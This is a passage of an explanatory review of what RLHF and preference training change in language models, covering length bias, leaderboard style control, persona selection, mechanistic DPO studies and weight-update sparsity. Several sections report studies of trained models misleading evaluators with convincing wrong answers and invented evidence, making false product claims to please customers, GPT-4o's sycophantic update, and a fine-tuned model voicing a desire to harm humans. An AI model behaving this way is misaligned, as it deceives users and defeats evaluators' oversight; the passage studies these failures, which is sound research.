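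A similar calculation for InstructGPT suggests that preference data can have a large effect while containing very little information. Even if all of the roughly 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, each would contain at most 18.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 362,880 possible orders, and together they would come to about 76 kilobytes. That is half the size of the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Preference data may matter most in that search, by providing a small amount of information about which of the many things a model can write people want.

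## Answers that look better to judges

People don't always pick the better of two answers. A labeller who can't check the facts may choose the longer or more confidently worded one. A reward model trained on such choices tends to give higher scores to the same features, so RLHF can raise ratings even if the answers don't improve.

Ratings may be a flawed measure of improvement, because some of their rise may come from features that win judges' approval without making an answer more correct or more useful. These features can be content as well as format, such as an invented statistic, which can be very persuasive. The format-and-style account instead concerns what training changes, and those changes can be real improvements, since a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow.

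Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that make the claim precise. *R\** is what developers really want, such as a correct answer, and it may take experts without a time limit to establish it. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the rating that ordinary evaluators give under ordinary constraints. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the score that drives the training, usually the reward model's. If the suspicion is right, *R*<sup>human</sup> rises along with it during RLHF while *R\** rises less, or not at all. (When *R*<sup>train</sup> rises and *R*<sup>human</sup> falls, the problem is over-optimisation, which is easier to catch because people can see that the answers have got worse.)

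### How much of the gain is length

Length is the easiest feature to test because it can be counted. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on answers to technical questions at Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model had written the good and bad replies in a conversation, following instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

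Answers got longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the higher reward was due to length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and RLHF models within each band. Any gain that remained within a band could not have come from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about quality:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

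The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length *L*, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models standing in for human judges compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT → RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
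| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate against SFT: ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low, because hardly any SFT answers were as long as the RLHF ones and few length bands contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, which is still small.

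The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the last row of the table makes it unlikely that the judges were simply counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did slightly worse than an ordinary SFT answer. The policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate dropped to 53%. They suspect that the penalty stops the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to write more descriptively to reach the target length. If so, a reward with no information about quality produced some real improvement, which makes it harder to credit RLHF's win over SFT to what the reward model has learned about people's preferences.

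Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people had preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers rebalanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

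On Stack, by contrast, RLHF after the same rebalancing produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF's answers 57% of the time. Length therefore seems to dominate when a reward model learns little else from its data. InstructGPT's reward models, which predicted about 70% of labellers' choices, presumably learned more besides length than the WebGPT one did, so the 2% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

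### Taking style out of the leaderboards

Developers often support claims of progress with leaderboards, which have the same weakness. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

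Their remedy was a regression that predicts the judge's choice between model *m* and baseline *b*:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta \mathrm{len}}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here σ turns a number into a probability. The θ terms represent how good each model is, and the last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term measures the effect of the length difference, Δlen, which the researchers divide by its standard deviation *s* and pass through the tanh function so that very large differences add little. After fitting the model, they set Δlen to zero to calculate the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed.

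The correction lowered the scores of open models trained with RLHF the most. A small Mistral model that Snorkel AI had tuned with DPO, and which used best-of-16, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. After the correction, the two were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert suggests that such models became so wordy because many open preference datasets used GPT-4 to pick the better answers, and GPT-4 favours long answers that resemble its own. Preference training then makes that kind of text more likely, and the leaderboard's GPT-4 judge favours it again.

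Corrected scores also agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose one. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.07). Because Arena voters also like long answers, the closer agreement suggests that GPT-4 favored them more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality.

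LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, made a similar adjustment to the human votes. The Arena already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes "style control", which adds terms to the formula for the relative difference between two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, a modest advantage but enough to rearrange a close leaderboard.

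| Arena rank, before → after style control | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Other leaderboards have since adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The Arena team has also extended its own method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and emotional tone to the features it controls for, after noticing that newer models on the Arena were more expressive than older ones.

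These adjustments can remove too much or too little. LMSYS points out that an answer may be longer because it works through the reasoning, which also makes it more likely to be right, so a regression that removes the effect of length also removes some of that benefit. Features that nobody has measured, such as unwarranted confidence, still count towards a model's estimated strength.

### When judges can't check

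A regression on style would not detect answers that are wrong but convincing. To find those, researchers need to know which answers are right, so Wen and colleagues set up a study in which the correct answers were known.

One of their tasks was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with thorough tests. For each task, the researchers applied RLHF to a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate their evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with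 a couple of simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. RLHF barely changed how many of the answers and programs were correct, but the judges accepted more of them as correct.

| Before → after RLHF | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Arena reward | APPS |
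|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| How often evaluators were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the worst case, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. Those programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, but wrong programs often passed all of them. On QuALITY, both models invented evidence, but the SFT model's was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its answer, while the RLHF model gave a consistent argument for the wrong choice.

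This study became the standard evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead, but a later check of its code has badly weakened the QuALITY half of that evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the training setup. The code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A policy trained on such examples can't learn to be right more often, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. When they reran the version with the Arena reward, using newer Llama models and only minor fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared. Once they had fixed the main bugs as well, RLHF appeared to improve correctness a great deal. They did not rerun the other two experiments, and they don't dispute that human feedback creates an incentive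 to mislead.

The QuALITY figures are therefore weak evidence. The APPS result is stronger, but its reward came from a weak automatic check, whereas ordinary RLHF uses a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues can reply that the check's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. Together, their study and the failed replication suggest that RLHF improves how answers look more than how good they are when the policy can't produce better answers or the judge can't recognise them.

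Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the judge cannot check the answer. "Bullshit" is used in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. In a simulated shop, an assistant had access to details of three products, and a customer who could see only the prices asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the question open. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

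| How often the assistant claimed the product had the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It did | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The assistant had no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It did not | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating after RLHF, far more than before. The training does not seem to have muddled the model about the facts. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products, and took the probability it gave to an option as its "belief" *p*. They compared this with *y*, which is 1 if the assistant told the customer that a statement was true and 0 if it said it was false:

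$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

The correlation *r* is near 1 for a model whose claims follow its beliefs and near −1 for one that consistently claims the opposite, so both get an index near 0. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

The shop setting explains much of the size of these effects. Customers can't check the model's claims, and their satisfaction is measured before the product arrives, so training rewards the model for saying yes. Liang and colleagues also used a language model to label subtler faults, including "paltering", or misleading someone with true statements. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These labels are shaky, because people who tried to apply them barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect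 agreement and 0 is chance). The result on claims about product features is much firmer, because the researchers had set the facts themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT, a product used by millions of people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

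According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

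Like the training, the checks before launch failed because they relied partly on users' approval. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the model.

This supports the claim that approval can mislead a developer more strongly than the claim that RLHF itself produces sycophancy. OpenAI made several changes at once in the update and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The reward signal that had kept sycophancy down was also part of reinforcement learning, so the method had both limited and encouraged sycophancy, depending on what it rewarded.

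### Presentation as part of the answer

In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert argues that critics who call RLHF "just style" underrate style. He says that how an answer is written is closely connected to what it conveys, and that making a model more enjoyable to use is valuable. He prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one after SFT only and one after a form of DPO designed to limit length.

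The SFT answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO answer is roughly twice as long, with a numbered list, bold labels and sections on applications and challenges. Lambert describes the information in the two as similar, but only the DPO answer explains the central idea, which is to infer a reward function from pairwise comparisons. The SFT answer mentions preferences only as one item in a list of kinds of feedback. The DPO answer also spends many words on topics outside the question. A reader could reasonably prefer it for its content, its layout or its apparent thoroughness, and you couldn't tell which from a single vote.

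Scores on objective tests give mixed evidence. Lambert quotes a report from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO improved their models' ratings in human comparisons but lowered their benchmark scores. This would be expected if preference training made answers look better while reducing the models' ability, although Lambert suspects that the data were mostly to blame. In the same Interconnects post, he quotes Meta's announcement of Llama 3, which credits PPO and DPO with greatly improving the model's reasoning and coding. Meta's explanation was that the model could sometimes produce a correct solution but couldn't select it until preference training taught it how. Neither quotation includes figures. Better appearance alone is also a poor explanation for InstructGPT's large gain on TruthfulQA, though it fits the model's extra fabrications fairly well.

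The two companies' reports can both be true, because developers choose how strongly to optimize for judges' preferences. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 team had checkpoints with higher scores on chat benchmarks but chose one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. He also describes a case in which longer answers seem to have been worth the extra length. Starling Beta, a model trained with PPO, wrote more than the chat model it started from and rose ten places on the Arena. The Arena had not yet introduced style control, so some of the rise may have come from length alone.

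### Separating appearance from substance

None of these studies combines human judges, an answer key and a control for style. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of equal length but used simulated judges and had no answer key. Wen and colleagues had human judges and an answer key but did not control for style. The Arena has human votes and a correction for style, but no record of which answers were right and no SFT checkpoint to compare with.

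A better test would train two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one with a learned reward model and the other with a reward based only on length. If the second model wins as often as the first, the learned preferences have added nothing that judges can detect. Editors would then rewrite every answer to a common length and layout without changing its claims, and people would judge both versions, first quickly and then with time and sources. If the RLHF model's advantage disappears in the rewritten answers, it came from presentation. That presentation may still be useful, which researchers could test by measuring whether people who read the original answers learn more or make fewer mistakes than people who read the rewritten ones. If the advantage survives rewriting but disappears when people check the facts, the model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

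The policy also has to be able to improve at the task, or the experiment will repeat the mistake that Chandna and colleagues found. The judges need testing too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested people and language models on machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, and they report a worrying bias in how both rated the answers with factual errors. For advice that people act on, such as what to buy, even careful judges may approve too early, so researchers would have to ask them again once the product has arrived.

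## Selecting an assistant character, and what changes inside the network

To predict web text well, a base model has to imitate many kinds of writer, from physicists to forum commenters. Later training may make one of these characters, a helpful assistant, the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its data. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim the idea is original, and others had discussed it since at least 2022.

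Like the format account, the character account assumes that the base model already has most of what a chatbot needs. The two accounts differ on what should carry over to new situations. Learning to answer in numbered lists shouldn't make a model more honest. But patience, care and honesty tend to go together in human writing, so a model that has learned to answer as a careful expert might also behave like one in situations its training didn't cover.

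### How rewarding answers could select a character

Character selection is closely related to reward tilting. Suppose a reference model's answers come from a mixture of characters *c*, each with some probability of being the one who replies:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), as the optimal RLHF policy does, also changes the weight of each character:

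$$p^*(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x, c)}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Characters whose answers tend to score well become more likely, even though the reward model scores only answers. Suppose a careful expert writes 20% of the replies and a careless poster writes the other 80%, and that 90% of the expert's answers are good, compared with 30% of the poster's. If good answers score 1, others score 0 and β is 1, tilting raises the expert's share to about 30%. If the same character had to answer ten such prompts, the expert's share would rise to about 98%.

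However, the RLHF objective treats each prompt separately and does not constrain answers to prompts outside the training set. Rewards on ten prompts may change the answer to an eleventh, depending on whether the network uses a shared representation of who is speaking. Under the character account, it does. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this account in which fine-tuning amounts to Bayesian updating about the author of the text, similar to Korbak and Perez's interpretation of RLHF. They consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

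### Conduct that training never demonstrated

The best evidence against a pure format account comes from fine-tuning experiments that Marks and colleagues review. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a desire to harm humans. When researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this broad effect. The format was the same, but insecure code suggests a malicious or careless author only when nobody asked for it.

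In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any demonstrations. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Both results show that training can change a model's behavior by changing what it represents about a character. But neither experiment trained on people's preferences, so they don't show that ordinary RLHF improves chatbots this way.

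Marks and colleagues also had a finished chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete a user's message. In the message, the user promised the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and the text stopped just before the result. Heads led to a probability problem, of a kind the model prefers, and tails led to a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

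A format for answers wouldn't produce this result, since the model was completing the user's words. The simplest character account doesn't predict it either, because the user is a different character and so the coin should have been fair. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the model has acquired preferences of its own. In other settings, the chatbot's training has little visible effect. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

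It is unclear how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains. Some features in chat models are absent from the base model, including ones related to refusal and to questions about the model's emotions, although in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. Features inherited from pretraining may also be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the reuse of pretrained features look more common than it is.

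### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. For each role, they averaged a middle layer's activations over the answers in which the model took on the role. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages varied most.

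The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, each model's default voice was about 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, the default voice was much nearer the middle.

The assistant axis is the average activation in the default voice minus the average across fully played roles. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this vector while a model writes changes how the model describes itself. When told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With its activations pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic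 prose.

Two tests suggest that much of this axis already exists in base models. Lu and colleagues fed the role-played answers of Gemma's chat version to its base model and found almost the same main directions as in the chat version. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them, but not that it would write as any of them by default. They also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". This made the completions describe more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more traits such as friendliness and kindness. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being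 an AI, in post-training.

The chat models can also still take on other characters. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). The assistant character therefore looks more like a default that context can override than a permanent replacement for the base model's repertoire.

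The axis is weaker evidence for character over format than its name suggests. Ghosts and reviewers differ in prose style as well as values, so it could partly measure how businesslike the writing is. The base models' statements about their jobs and traits suggest that it captures more than style. Lu and colleagues did not compare SFT models with RLHF models, so their results don't show which stage of training moved the default voice to the professional end. None of their models was a frontier system, and none used extended reasoning in the tests.

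### Which stage changes the character

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) could separate the training stages because OLMo 3 7B has public checkpoints from pretraining and from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. For each trait, they took the model's average activations when it wrote with the trait and subtracted its average activations when it wrote with the opposite trait. They then added the resulting vector to a model's activations and had GPT-4.1-mini score how much more strongly the trait appeared.

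Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). The vector for humour developed much later than the one for evil. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

After SFT, the vectors had less effect on impoliteness, as one might expect from polite demonstrations. Their effect on evil and sycophancy did not fall until after DPO, and training with verifiable rewards reduced it only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

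In this result, the character changes with preference learning, so it is relevant to comparing SFT with RLHF, although the method was offline DPO. Another limitation is that the researchers measured how much a trait increased when they pushed the model towards it, not how often the model showed it unprompted.

### How DPO suppresses toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced a behavioural change to particular parts of a network. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its general language quality changed little.

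Much of a language model's processing takes place in blocks of neurons called MLPs. The output of one block is approximately

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here *x* is the network's running representation of the text. Each neuron *i* compares *x* with its key vector *k<sub>i</sub>* and adds its value vector *v<sub>i</sub>* to the output, scaled by how closely *x* and *k<sub>i</sub>* match. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

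DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. In every set of parameters that Lee and colleagues compared, the cosine similarity between the values before and after training was above 0.99. Small changes across earlier layers shifted *x* so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, which made those neurons less active. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic capability rather than removing it.

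Their account of which neurons matter was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, set only the toxic neurons in a pretrained model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. DPO had made small adjustments throughout the MLPs. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the rest towards it, with a net reduction. Copying the activations of all the neurons that had shifted away reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The value vectors again barely changed, so the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxic features changes, but the finding that they survive still holds.

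These studies support explanations in which preference training changes how often a model uses what it already has. They can't distinguish between those explanations, because a model might avoid insults through a change in style, a politer character or lower probability for low-scoring text. But preference training can evidently suppress toxic text without selecting an assistant character, since it did so in GPT-2 medium, which had never learned to act as an assistant. The location of the changes doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because quite different internal changes can have similar effects on behaviour. Chen and colleagues removed measured toxicity from Llama 2 7B by replacing only its final layer, whereas DPO spread its changes through the network.

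### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the parameters that differed before and after each stage of training, mostly in publicly released models. Their definition of "reinforcement learning" includes DPO.

| Training | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|
| SFT stages of released models | 6–15% |
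| DPO after SFT, Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO after SFT, Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO on mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT on the model's own selected answers, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |
| DPO on answers unlike the model's own, Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |

The changed parameters lay in nearly every layer. The updates changed few entries in each matrix, but they were almost full-rank, so they weren't limited to adjustments along a few directions. When the researchers repeated a DPO run, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, and it scored as well or better on their tests.

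The last two rows suggest that the algorithm matters less than the data. SFT changed few parameters when the model learned from its own answers, and DPO changed most of them when the answers were unfamiliar. Removing the KL penalty made little difference. In one test, 68.8% of parameters were unchanged without it and 69.8% with it. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

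Numerical precision complicates this. The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a step of 0.000003, typical at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning, is usually lost to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, are dense, and attributes the sparse updates to this rounding combined with small learning rates. The released models in the table presumably differed in learning rate, which may explain some of the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning.

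The count also depends on the method. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but this can hide real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls such a fixed threshold unreliable and uses a test suited to bfloat16. With that test, 53.8% and 36.3% of weights stayed the same in two models after reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than SFT, but "small subnetwork" is a poor description of a change to nearly two-thirds of the weights in one model. The reinforcement learning used mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so these results don't give a corrected figure for chatbots trained on human preferences.

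Sparse updates make it less likely that preference training rebuilds a model's knowledge from scratch. They are equally consistent with training that teaches a new format, teaches a new default character or reweights existing answers. They don't rule out new skills either, since changing a few weights in every layer can alter a computation considerably. Behaviour can even change without any change in the weights. Lu and colleagues made Qwen claim to have been born in Brazil just by adding a vector to its activations.

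## Sharpening the model's own distribution

Training that only reweights a model's existing answers still needs a way to choose which ones to make more likely. It could use the model's own probabilities or an outside reward, and researchers sometimes call both "sharpening". In RLHF, people's preferences may add little if the model's probabilities are enough to pick out its better answers. Otherwise, the improvement depends on what the preferences add.

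In the strict sense, sharpening means taking each answer's probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The optimal RLHF policy instead uses reward tilting, which multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β). Unlike sharpening, this needs a judge to supply the reward.

Suppose a model gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sharpening with α = 2 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a judge gives C a reward of 1 and the others 0, tilting with β = 0.5 multiplies C's probability by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

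| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sharpened, α = 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Tilted towards C, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Sharpening can't change the order of the answers, because squaring two probabilities leaves the larger one larger. Only tilting can put the least likely answer first. A formula in Li and Liu (2026), *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, shows when this happens. Answer *a* overtakes answer *b* if

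$$R(a) - R(b) > \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}$$

In the example, C has to score at least 0.46 more than A.

If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability, tilting becomes sharpening with α = 1 + 1/β. The two may also overlap in practice. If labellers favour text that sounds familiar, a reward model trained on their choices will partly reward text that is already likely under the language model.

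Sharpening can change accuracy even though it preserves the order of individual answers. Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over 40 different mistakes. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises accuracy from 20% to about 71%, because each mistake was rare. Now suppose the model spreads 0.8 evenly over 40 wordings of a correct answer and gives a single mistake with probability 0.2. The same operation lowers accuracy from 80% to about 29%. Sharpening therefore helps most when the model concentrates its correct responses on one answer and spreads its mistakes over many. That is more plausible for a short calculation than for a request for advice, which has many good answers.

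### Improvement without a judge

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that sharpening can improve a model without adding information because the obstacle to better answers is computation. A model can easily work out the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most likely answer is much harder, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss it. A model may therefore be able to recognise a good answer by its high probability but rarely produce it.

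Huang and colleagues formalise this with a "self-reward" equal to the log-probability of an answer under the original model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Let *y\*(x)* be the answer that maximises this reward for prompt *x*. A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$P_x\big[\hat{\pi}(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The new model therefore gives the original model's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. In practice, any δ below 0.5 is enough, because greedy decoding always finds an answer that has more than half of the probability.

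This definition concerns only likelihood. Whether likely answers are also good ones is an empirical question.

Huang and colleagues study two ways to train a sharpened model. One draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but replaces the reward model with the self-reward. Both depend on how often the original model produces its own most likely answer. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, a method that learns from samples needs on the order of 1,000 draws to find it. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can avoid needing so many draws for some classes of model.

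To test whether a model's more likely answers are more often correct, the researchers used seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and logic. They drew up to 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random draw for every model on every task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model improved on at least one task. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws. Selecting by average log-probability per token or by majority vote among the final answers, which also need no outside judge, generally worked better than selecting by total log-probability.

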